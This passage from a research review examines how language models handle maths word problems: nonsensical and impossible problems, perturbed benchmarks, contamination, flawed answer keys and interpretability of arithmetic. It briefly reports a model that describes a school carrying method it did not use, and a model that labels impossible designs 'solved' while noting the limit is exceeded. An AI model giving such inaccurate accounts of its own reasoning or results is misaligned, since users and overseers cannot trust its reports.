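| SVAMP | 78.6 | 93.2 | 92.6 | 91.6 | 92.4 |
| GSM8K | 82.6 | 95.0 | 96.8 | 98.6 | 98.0 |
| Mathematics education | 79.2 | 84.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 97.9 |
| Classic problematic problems | 51.3 | 56.9 | 71.8 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The model o3 solved all 213 standard problems on all five tries. The mathematics education set included 20 problems from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, who had averaged 41% on those problems. Since the PISA problems were public and the models had probably seen them, Strohmaier and colleagues also wrote 20 new problems with the same mathematics but different stories. o3 solved all of these too, so memory of the published problems can't explain its score.

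o3 did less well on problematic problems. It took the real situation into account in 85% of its answers to contextual problems, up from 47% for GPT-3.5-turbo. But on nonsensical problems, it calculated a result without noting anything odd in 29% of its answers, and noted something odd but calculated anyway in another 16%, so nearly half of its answers in this category were unacceptable.

Many of these failures came from problems that nobody had designed as traps. Strohmaier and colleagues found that 17 of their 100 SVAMP problems were weird and nine were nonsensical. o3 made no mistakes on standard problems, so its 42 unacceptable answers to SVAMP must all have come from those 26. An answer to a weird problem was unacceptable only if its arithmetic was wrong, which is unusual for o3, so most of the 42 were probably among its 45 answers to the nine nonsensical problems. By contrast, the models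 declined most often to answer questions like the captain's age, where the numbers are obviously irrelevant.

SVAMP's answer key has a number for each of these nine problems, so in an ordinary benchmark run, a model that objects to a problem instead of calculating the number is marked wrong.

In 1993 the mathematics educator Brian Greer published a problem about a man who needs a rope to stretch between two poles 12 metres apart but has only pieces 1.5 metres long. Dividing gives eight pieces, but tying knots uses up some of the rope, so he needs more than eight. Nearly every attempt at the problem failed. The four original models never gave an acceptable answer, and GPT-5 gave only one.

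### Whether the models make sense of the problems

Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that language models "don't make sense of word problems". In their view, the models translate text directly into a solution without building a situation model. They base this partly on the models' answers and partly on an argument about how language models produce text.

The answers provide only mixed support. Direct translation gives ten planks, eight pieces of rope, and four and a half balloons each when four children share 18. A solver who always translated directly would fail nearly every contextual problem, but o3 passed 85% of the time. It may have remembered the answers, since the classic problems have been in print for decades and Strohmaier and colleagues wrote new versions of the PISA problems but not of these. The good results don't establish that o3 represented the situations, but direct translation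 alone can't easily explain them.

The argument about text is that a model asked for three plus two doesn't calculate; it has learned that "five" usually follows those words, and everything it writes comes from probabilities of this kind. The same would be true of a model that answered every nonsensical problem perfectly, so the test results don't strengthen the argument. The argument also describes only the last step. A model does choose each fragment from a list of probabilities, but the computation that produces them might or might not include something like a situation model. Strohmaier and colleagues write that there is "no hidden layer to analyze", but language models have many hidden layers, which other researchers study directly.

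Strohmaier and colleagues allow that children who calculate the captain's age may only be following classroom rules, but they don't consider that a model might fail for a similar reason. They do expect that different training or prompts would improve the results. If telling a model to check for unrealistic problems is enough to change its answer, the model was able to recognise the flaw but didn't do so unprompted.

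Mathematics educators want pupils to ask whether an answer makes sense without being told to, and the models of 2025 fell short of that standard. There is good evidence that these models often failed to check whether a problem made sense, but much weaker evidence that they were unable to.

### Is it an error to answer an odd question?

Ten planks is the wrong answer whatever the questioner had in mind, because Steve can't get that many. It is less obvious what counts as an error on a nonsensical problem. Strohmaier and colleagues told the models that they were solving a word problem, which implies that there is something to solve. A questioner who has mistyped a number may also prefer a calculation to a refusal.

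Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024), in *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math*, argue that people write mathematics for other people and that its form carries information about what the writers want. They had GPT-4o write stories to match equations, then extract the equations from the stories. It recovered the equation in its original arrangement 52% of the time and in the reversed but logically equivalent arrangement 0.1% of the time. So the stories preserved information about the arrangement, even though it makes no difference to the arithmetic. A model sensitive to such cues could reasonably treat a text that looks like a school exercise as a request for a number.

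One of GPT-4.1's answers gave Jill −3 peaches, "which is unusual, but let's continue as per the math". If the problem counts as nonsensical, the coding scheme rates this answer no higher than one that calculates without comment. That is stricter than necessary, because the answer gives the questioner both the result and a warning, which is a good answer for many purposes. Leaving out such answers lowers o3's failure rate on nonsensical problems from about 45% to 29%.

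Calculating without pointing out a problem's flaws is harder to defend. In one case, o3 multiplied savings of $275 a week by a harvest season of 1,181 weeks, almost 23 years, and reported the total. A pupil who relied on such answers would learn nothing about checking them. Some newer benchmarks explicitly require models to recognize flawed questions. *Soohak* (2026), a test of research-level mathematics, includes such questions and marks an answer wrong if it treats one as well posed. It also rejects refusals that don't engage with the mathematics.

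### Impossible problems in 2026

More recent tests suggest that the wording of the request has a large effect on whether models identify unsolvable problems. Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, gave six open models 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, made by removing or contradicting essential information. The problems were well above elementary level, ranging from high-school to olympiad mathematics. When the instructions said only to solve each problem step by step, the two Qwen3 models identified about a quarter of the unsolvable ones, and most of the others did worse. All six identified far more when the instructions added that they could call a problem unsolvable. However, two models adapted to French or Greek also rejected many more solvable problems in that language, so some of the improvement came from a general increase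 in rejections.

The largest gap between what a model can judge and what it answers appears in engineering problems. Yang and Wang (2026) asked 12 models about steel beams and spinning disks in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*. In half the problems, the stated load or speed was more than the beam or disk could withstand, so at least one of the requested quantities didn't exist. The models had to give their results and label each problem "solved" or "cannot solve".

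Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rejected only one of 20 impossible beams in the main test, even though it calculated the collapse load accurately when asked for that alone. Yang and Wang then tested it on 40 new impossible designs. When they asked for a full set of results, it accepted 21 of the designs, and in ten of those replies it wrote that the load or speed was over the limit but still reported "solved". When they asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed, it rejected all 40 impossible designs and none of 40 possible ones.

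Neither poor calculation nor an inability to judge feasibility can explain that result. Yang and Wang suspected that the model was accepting impossible beams to keep the other, valid answers it had been asked for. They tested this by varying the number of valid answers, but Opus 5 rejected more impossible beams, not fewer, when there were more valid answers to lose. Incentives did matter in another experiment. When a correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost nine, the older Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disks, up from five.

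The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, hardly needed such help. Under the ordinary instructions, they rejected all 70 flawed problems, some of them only 0.01% over the limit, without rejecting any valid ones. This shows that a language model can reliably decline impossible problems without being warned about them, which counts against the idea that producing text one fragment at a time makes this impossible. However, these are not school problems, and the results don't show how either model would answer the rope question.

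A question much more like the one about Steve's planks spread online in early 2026. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that a Mastodon user told four chatbots he wanted to wash his car and the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) examined this failure by measuring the probabilities that seven open models gave to each answer. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven gave walking a higher probability than driving on all six phrasings of the question. Removing or contradicting the distance moved every model towards driving, which suggests that the number led them to the wrong answer, much as the word "more" does with children. The car still had some effect, since at any given distance the models leaned less towards walking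 than for a trip to a coffee shop, but for most of them the difference was too small to change the answer.

Even here, a single failure is weak evidence of what a model can do. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving, the correct answer, in none of 20 trials with one long prompt, six of 20 with another, and all 20 with only a short set of instructions for reasoning in a fixed order. In a follow-up with the short instructions, it was correct in all 100 trials.

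Training probably matters as well. BullshitBench consists of nonsense questions about subjects such as law, medicine and software. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models from every developer accepted such questions at least half the time until late 2025, when some Claude models began to object more than 70% of the time. Arena, which describes the test's second version, attributes the difference between developers to specific training choices. If so, developers can at least partly train away a model's tendency to answer whatever is asked.

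### Same answers, different processes

In the table of OpenAI's models, o3 and GPT-5 have almost the same score on the classic problems, but only GPT-5 ever solved the rope problem. A total score doesn't show which problems a solver got right, or how. Comparing individual errors gives more information. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) does this for 142 people and 46 models, using short questions about everyday situations.

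In one question, soup is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the solver has to choose what happens to the soup. The expected answer is that it gets colder. People and models often got this wrong, but both did well when the soup was on the stove. People answered 71% of all the questions correctly. They tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw a question again, so they weren't simply guessing.

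The model whose errors most resembled people's, Gemma 4 12B, was right only 61% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, well above people, but their errors were less like people's. An earlier study of logic puzzles, *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2023), also found that models solved some puzzles that people do very badly on. A model can therefore become less human-like as it becomes more accurate, so its accuracy is a poor guide to whether it reasons as people do.

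Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching. For the models, they have evidence from altering the activity of individual neurons. They can't do this to people, so their conclusion about people depends on people making errors similar to the models'. But the same error can have more than one cause. For example, a person might choose "warmer" because that word often goes with "stove", or might picture the scene and assume that nobody would mention the stove unless it was heating the soup.

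Correct answers are ambiguous in the same way, because a solver may remember a well-known puzzle like Steve's planks. Changing the numbers can reveal this. If Steve has four 3.5-metre planks and needs 2-metre pieces, the remembered answer is eight, direct arithmetic gives seven, and accounting for the offcuts gives four.

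## Altered, unseen and mislabelled problems: tests of what a score measures

If the lengths of Steve's planks are changed, a solver who only remembers the published answer gets the problem wrong. Researchers have applied the same idea to whole benchmarks. A solver with a general method for GSM8K's problems should still succeed if Beth becomes Maria, if she bakes seven batches instead of four, if the text mentions the colour of her oven, or if someone writes a new problem of the same kind. If a model's score falls after such a change, part of the original score may have come from something less general than a method. But the change may also have made the problems harder, and most disputes about these tests are over which explanation is right.

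The changes bear on different inferences from a score:

| Change to the test | Inference in doubt if the score changes a lot |
|---|---|
| Correcting the answer key | The original score shows how many items the model solved |
| New names, new numbers or newly written problems | The model can solve fresh items of the same kind |
| An added sentence that doesn't affect the answer | The model represents the situation in the text |
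| More steps | The model reasons reliably through a long chain |

All of these tests stay within grade-school arithmetic, so none of them can establish that a model reasons well in other domains.

### Deleted questions and added sentences

The first tests removed information from the problems. In 2021, Patel and colleagues deleted the question from each problem, and the best solvers of the time still gave the expected answer to most of them. The solvers must therefore have been exploiting regularities in how people write such problems.

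Two years later, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added information instead, in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. Their benchmark, GSM-IC, has about 58,000 problems, each made by inserting one irrelevant sentence into one of 100 GSM8K problems. In one problem, Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4. The inserted sentence gives Maria's monthly rent as $10, which doesn't change the answer of $76. Shi and colleagues used problems that models could solve in their original form, so they could attribute new errors to the added sentence.

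Accuracy fell sharply. This matters outside the classroom because, as *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) points out, real inputs often contain true but irrelevant statements. However, the models did better when the instructions told them to ignore irrelevant information. So in some of their errors, the models could tell that Maria's rent had nothing to do with Lucy's balance but used it anyway because they treated it as part of the exercise.

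### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, ran the best-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates in which the names and numbers could vary, set a range for each number, and added conditions, for example that the answer must be a whole number. They then generated 50 versions of each problem, making 50 tests of 100 questions each. They gave these to 25 models, with eight worked examples in every prompt and an instruction to reason step by step.

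They also made harder versions by adding one or two clauses that required more work. For another set, called GSM-NoOp, they added clauses that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
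| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. The three kinds of change support that claim to very different degrees.

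### Sampling error and harder numbers

A model's score on 100 questions is an estimate of how it would do on an unlimited supply of similar ones. The standard error measures how far such estimates typically are from the true value. If the questions are independent and the model gets a proportion *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 95% on 100 questions, that is √(0.95 × 0.05/100) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. For the same score on GSM8K's full test set of 1,319 questions, it is 0.6 points.

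A common rule of thumb allows two standard errors in each direction, which is more than 4 points on the small test and just over 1 on the large one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that the usual formulas, including this one, give error bars that are too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. The Wilson interval, which is better suited to small samples, gives a range of about 89% to 98% for a model that gets 95 out of 100.

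With this much uncertainty, most of the declines after the names and numbers changed could be due to chance. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) compared each model's scores on the original and altered problems and found no statistically significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the altered problems and one did significantly better.

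Two of those four results look doubtful for another reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues list the same score on the new problems, 25.6%, for the base model Gemma-7b and its instruction-trained version, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama3-8b also share a score, 74.6%, after scoring 61% and 74% on the originals. The study's largest fall and largest rise both come from these pairs, so these extremes may be reporting errors.

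Scores also varied across the 50 tests, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9b. Chance alone produces variation of this size, though Mirzadeh and colleagues found it striking. A model with a 79% probability of solving each question would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points across 100-question tests, and Gemma2-9b's was only 3.0.

Changing the problems may still have lowered scores. A test with 100 original questions will often miss a real drop of 3 or 4 points in a single model. Ivanova and colleagues found some evidence of an overall decline when they analysed seven models from different families together (*p* = 0.023 or 0.039, depending on whether they took the largest or smallest model from each family).

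The decline may still be due to harder arithmetic, since the new problems often contain larger numbers. In one original problem, a child has 62 toys, including 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and the rest are bouncy balls. The solver has to find the number of bouncy balls, which is 14. The template requires a total of 100 to 500 toys and an answer of at least 85, so it can't produce the original problem. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often Phi-3.5-mini made mistakes in addition and estimated that it would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers, compared with 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is not far from the model's actual decline of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the estimated difference was less than 1 point.

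In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the original models and analysed the results with a statistical method that allows some questions to be harder than others. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new problems had larger numbers overall, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

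Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that the models can handle numbers of this size. They checked every equation that Gemma2-9b-it wrote and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the altered problems. If a typical problem takes four calculations, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points. The model's score fell by 8 points, so arithmetic errors explain less than a third of its decline.

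The remaining causes seem to differ between models. Długosz and colleagues reworded the eight worked examples in the prompt in four ways, and for five of the eight affected models the decline was no longer significant with any of the rewordings. Phi-2 still did worse when it had to solve problems in prose, but not when it wrote a short program to do the calculations, which suggests that its difficulty was arithmetic. Another small model, gemma-2b, did better when the examples first listed which quantity belonged to which object, so its difficulty was closer to a failure to represent the situation. Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation for the declines of gemma-2-9b and Mathstral except that the models were repeating patterns from training.

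### Should a reasoner ever be inconsistent?

Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that most of their results on new names and numbers aren't significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. The critics treat each answer like the toss of a weighted coin. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that someone who understands a problem should solve every version in which only the names differ, rather than have an 80% chance on each, and that someone who doesn't understand it should fail every version. Gemma2-9b solved some problems in their original form but failed them when the names changed.

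A model's average score can stay the same even when the set of problems it solves changes, so comparing its results across versions of the same problem gives more information than comparing averages. It is also better evidence of whether the model can reliably solve new problems.

It is less clear that occasional inconsistency shows an absence of reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that people also make slips but believe these are very rare on such simple problems, though they didn't test any people. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues hired people to write problems of this kind and had others solve them independently. The solver's answer differed from the writer's in about a third of cases. Some of those problems were probably ambiguous, but the figure suggests that we shouldn't assume people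 are consistent on grade-school problems.

### Longer problems

Adding clauses that affect the answer had a larger effect than changing the numbers. In one of the original problems, a 60-minute call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so the answer is 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. In the longest version, the price falls again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, and bills over $10 get a 25% discount. The solver now has to split the call into 10, 15 and 35 minutes, add $6, $7.50 and $10.50 to get $24, notice that the discount applies, and take off a quarter to get $18.

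Scores should fall on problems with more steps even if a model reasons equally well at every step. If errors are independent and the model never corrects one, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 0.99² = 98% chance of solving a two-step problem and a 0.99⁸ = 92% chance of solving an eight-step one. At 95% per step, the chances are 90% and 66%. Lower scores on longer problems therefore don't by themselves show that a model isn't reasoning, since a careful but fallible person would also do worse on them.

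Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that their results show more than this, because scores fell faster as the problems grew. If each added clause required the same number of extra steps, and the model did each step equally reliably, each clause would reduce the score by the same proportion. Gemma2-27b-it's score instead fell by a larger proportion each time. It scored 90.2% on problems with one clause removed, 88.3% on the standard versions, 80.7% with one clause added and 63.4% with two, so it kept 98%, then 91%, then 79% of its previous score.

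That pattern rules out the simplest version of the compounding explanation. But the clauses don't all add the same amount of work, as Mirzadeh and colleagues note. To apply the discount in the phone problem, the solver has to check a condition, work out a percentage and subtract it. A clause that adds three steps can lower the score much more than one that adds one step, even if the reliability of each step stays the same.

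Arithmetic slips alone can't explain the failures on the longest problems, though. On these, 97.1% of Gemma2-9b-it's equations were still correct, so even with eight calculations per problem it would have solved 79% if it had always chosen the right ones, but it solved 41.8%. Most of its failures must have involved setting up the wrong calculation or leaving one out. Choosing the right calculations is part of reasoning on almost any definition, so the result undermines the claim that this model could reason reliably through many steps, although it doesn't show that the model had no general method for shorter problems.

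*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested stronger models on other kinds of task. A program generated tasks of adjustable difficulty that are easy but tedious for people. Models including o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed every kind of task once the difficulty was set high enough. Compounding errors would produce this result even in a model that uses the right method, since a solver that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 300-step task correctly only about 5% of the time. To show that a model lacks the right method, a study would need to find that it goes wrong early, or in the same way each time.

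### Five small kiwis

Sampling error can't explain why models do worse when problems include irrelevant clauses. Ivanova and colleagues, who were sceptical of most of the other findings, confirmed that all 25 models did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp, which adds such clauses. GPT-4o's score fell by 32 points.

In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. A solver who pictured the fruit would have had no reason to subtract any. The models seem to have treated a number followed by "smaller" as a cue to subtract, much as children treat "more" as a cue to add.

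Another problem asks how much Liam should pay "now" for school supplies, given that prices were 10% cheaper last year. The supplies cost $291 at the stated prices, but o1-preview, the strongest model in the study, reduced all the prices by 10% and answered $261.90. These errors are direct evidence against the inference that the models represented the situation, at least on the problems they got wrong.

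A third problem is less clear. Someone buys 10 loaves of sourdough at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The expected answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. On a literal reading, the donation doesn't change what the loaves cost. But a person who introduces a condition with "if" usually thinks it matters, so a reader could reasonably take the question to be about the food that remains.

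School word problems also rarely contain numbers that the solver doesn't need. A model trained on them could have learned the same convention as Jaffe's undergraduates, that every number in the text is there to be used. This would explain why it used the five kiwis.

Mirzadeh and colleagues partly tested this by replacing the eight worked examples in the prompt with eight from GSM-NoOp, whose solutions correctly ignored an irrelevant clause. If the models had only misunderstood the convention, these examples should have corrected them, but Llama-3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. The researchers also tried eight solved versions of the problem the model was about to see, all with the irrelevant clause left out. This didn't help those two models either, though it helped some weaker ones.

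A misunderstood convention is probably not the whole explanation for small models, but it could be for stronger ones. Ivanova and colleagues suggest testing this by telling the model that some of the information may be irrelevant. A similar instruction had helped on GSM-IC.

### Newly written problems

Templates can only produce variations of problems that already exist. Zhang and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from any language model. They kept the collection, GSM1k, private so that it couldn't enter anyone's training data.

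A fall in scores would mean little if the new problems were harder, so the researchers checked that they weren't. They requested problems with the same mix of step counts as GSM8K and discarded some so that the answers would be of similar size. People asked to pick out the one new problem from a set with four GSM8K problems succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. Two language models whose training data predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both.

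Because the two sets of problems are so closely matched in difficulty, a lower score on the new set is good evidence that something specific to GSM8K inflated the GSM8K score. The largest drops were about 8 points. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no difference.

Even the models with large gaps could solve many unseen problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K but still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems. Its GSM8K score therefore overstated how well it did on new problems, but it could not have gotten most of its correct answers by memorizing the test. For the leading models of 2024, the GSM1k results support the inference that a model with a high GSM8K score will also do well on new problems of the same kind.

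### Contamination

The obvious explanation for these gaps is contamination. Zhang and colleagues looked for it by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions, since a model usually assigns higher probability to text it has trained on. Models that assigned the questions higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship was modest (a rank correlation of 0.36).

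One exception is a model based on Mistral, which had one of the largest gaps even though the test questions were not especially predictable to it. Its developers had used a second model to grade steps in its reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on information about correct solutions. Another exception is the Llemma models, which had almost no gap even though, according to their developers, they had trained on a few GSM8K questions. Developers can also inflate a score without any leak, for example by collecting training problems that resemble the benchmark or by releasing whichever version scores best on it.

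Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found much more direct evidence of memorisation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, though for competition problems rather than elementary ones. They gave models the first 60% of each question in MATH-500 and had them continue the text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word in 54.6% of cases. It also answered 53.6% of the questions correctly without seeing the rest. The figures for Meta's Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size, were 3.8% and 2.4%. When the researchers repeated the test with problems published after Qwen2.5's release, Qwen completed none of them.

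This resembles the experiment with deleted questions, but it has a different explanation. The 2021 solvers could guess what a typical story would ask, but nobody could guess the exact wording of half of a competition test, so Qwen must have trained on many of these questions or copies of them. Its MATH-500 score is poor evidence that it can solve new competition problems. The result also casts doubt on studies in which Qwen models improved on this benchmark after training with random rewards. Qwen may still be able to do mathematics, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it also remembers.

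### Wrong answer keys and unmarked reasoning

As scores approach 100%, errors in the test itself matter more. If 2% of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions (about 26) are seriously flawed, they could account for well over half of the roughly 40 answers marked wrong for a model that scores 97%.

Researchers at MIT checked the GSM8K test set for errors in 2025 and released a corrected version called GSM8K-Platinum. They ran several leading models on the test set and inspected the 219 questions on which at least one model disagreed with the answer key. They removed 110 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, corrected the answers to 10 and kept the other 99 unchanged.

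On the original GSM8K test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B each made 45 errors. On the corrected version, Claude made 2 and Llama made 17. Nearly all of Claude's original errors therefore came from flaws in the test rather than persistent failures in reasoning, and those flaws had hidden a real difference in reliability between the two models. The method can still miss a bad question if every model's answer matches an incorrect answer key.

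Marking only the final number causes a different problem, because a model can reach the right number through faulty steps. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) avoids this by using proofs in a simple logical notation, which a program can check line by line. They report that GPT-4.1 scored 87.6% on MATH-500 but 35% on one of their easier proof-writing tasks. DeepSeek 3.1 scored 91.5% on MATH-500 and 49% on the proof task, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91% and 94%.

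Models with nearly equal mathematics scores can differ greatly in their ability to construct a valid argument. Many also wrote proofs containing steps that they correctly rejected when shown them alone. Formal proofs differ greatly from grade-school arithmetic, and a model may be worse at the notation than at the reasoning. Arkoudas and Batzoglou find that leading models often plan a proof well but make mistakes in writing it out. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that every step behind a correct final number was sound, even on hard problems.

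### From one generation of models to the next

Mirzadeh and colleagues also trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one added clause. The model got slightly better at such problems but worse at those with two added clauses. They took this as a sign that more training data won't improve the reasoning of language models.

Results from one small model and one kind of training can't establish a limit on all language models, and o1-preview, tested in the same study, didn't show the decline. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It scored 92.7% on the standard versions, 95.4% with one clause added and 94.0% with two. Its score still fell by almost 19 points when the added clause was irrelevant, compared with 62 points for Gemma2-27b-it.

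This trend has continued in later models. *GSM-SEM* (2026), which introduces a method for changing the facts of a problem as well as its wording, notes that most studies of altered problems used older or smaller models. The few that included newer ones found smaller declines. Długosz and colleagues reran 20 models from the original study, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so their results don't establish how current models would do.

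In the test by Strohmaier and colleagues, o3 had no trouble with PISA problems that had been given new stories. On the mathematical and algorithmic prompts of Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra came close to the consistency that Mirzadeh and colleagues expected of a true reasoner but did not find in the models of 2024. Gemini 4 Carbon, however, was far less consistent on the same prompts at reduced reasoning effort, so a current model can still be unreliable on easy problems if it does less written reasoning.

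## What happens inside a model when it solves an arithmetic problem

Answers alone rarely show how a solver reached them, even when the problems are altered or new. But researchers can record every number a language model computes on the way to an answer, change some of those numbers and run the model again. They have used this method to study how models add and subtract, and whether models represent anything like the situation in a word problem. Strohmaier and colleagues doubt that models represent such situations.

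### Reading and changing internal states

A language model turns each fragment of text into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier fragments to later ones, and thousands of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the list and adjusts its numbers. After the last layer, the model uses the final fragment's list to compute the probability of every possible next fragment.

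Researchers read these lists with a probe, a program trained to predict some fact from the numbers inside the model. They might run the model on thousands of sums, record the list at one layer for each sum, and train the probe to predict the answer. If the probe succeeds on new sums, that layer contains the answer in an easily extracted form, though the model may never use it. A powerful probe might also compute the answer itself, so researchers keep probes simple and often run the same probe on an untrained model for comparison.

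Researchers test what a model uses to solve a problem by switching off some of its neurons, or by copying a neuron's activity from one problem into another, which they call patching. If copying activity from an addition problem into a subtraction problem makes the model add, that activity helps cause the choice of operation. Switching off a neuron can make it look less important than it is, because other parts of the model may compensate.

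### Subtraction by many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used both methods to investigate whether models calculate with a general procedure or remember answers from training. They studied four models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B, on problems without words, such as 226 − 68.

The researchers first used patching to test which components affected the answer. They ran the model on "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. A few attention heads carried the numbers and the operation to the final position, where neurons in the later layers produced the answer. When the researchers kept only the important components and set everything else to its average activity, the model retained 96% of its performance, measured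 by how strongly it favoured the correct answer. A probe could extract the answer reliably only at the final position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

About 200 neurons in each of these later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to do the calculations. Most of them followed a recognisable rule. One responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and made answers in that range more likely. Others responded when the first number was even, or when the result left a certain remainder after division.

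Several rules of this kind can together give an answer that no single one gives. For 226 − 68, the rule about the range leaves 31 candidates. If other neurons boost results that end in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 remain, and a rule for results between 140 and 165 would then leave only 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because each rule adds a little support for certain results and the order doesn't matter.

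The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule, then tested whether the rules affected the model's answers. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems to which the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems. It didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still made the right answer more likely. When the researchers instead switched off neurons from all the rules relevant to a problem, accuracy fell much further.

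The rules also fail sometimes. Nikankin and colleagues found that the model had slightly more applicable rules for the problems it got wrong than for those it got right, though they had expected fewer. On the problems it got wrong, the rules gave the correct answer less support in total. A procedure such as column subtraction would not fail in this way, since it works for any pair of numbers if the solver carries it out correctly.

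### 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), reports a similar finding in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made of 30 million more interpretable units called features. They traced which features activated which others, then tested the result by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

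To add 36 and 59, the model uses two main paths at the same time:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a feature for "the sum is about 92".
- The other path works out the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates "the sum ends in 5".

The numbers ending in 5 nearest to 92 are 85, which is 7 away, and 95, which is 3 away, so the two paths together give 95. The estimate can be quite poor, because the nearest number with the right last digit is the correct answer as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum.

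The model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, as people do, and it also uses the table outside arithmetic exercises. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model used its feature for adding 6 and 9 to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. A model that had only memorised answers to written sums would be unlikely to use the same feature here.

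When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the researchers found the same two paths as before and no sign of carrying. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and that training separately shaped how it adds. A model asked how it solved a problem can therefore describe a correct method that it did not use.

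Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and their published examples come from that quarter. The study shows these mechanisms exist in one model, but not how often the model uses them.

### Rules or an algorithm?

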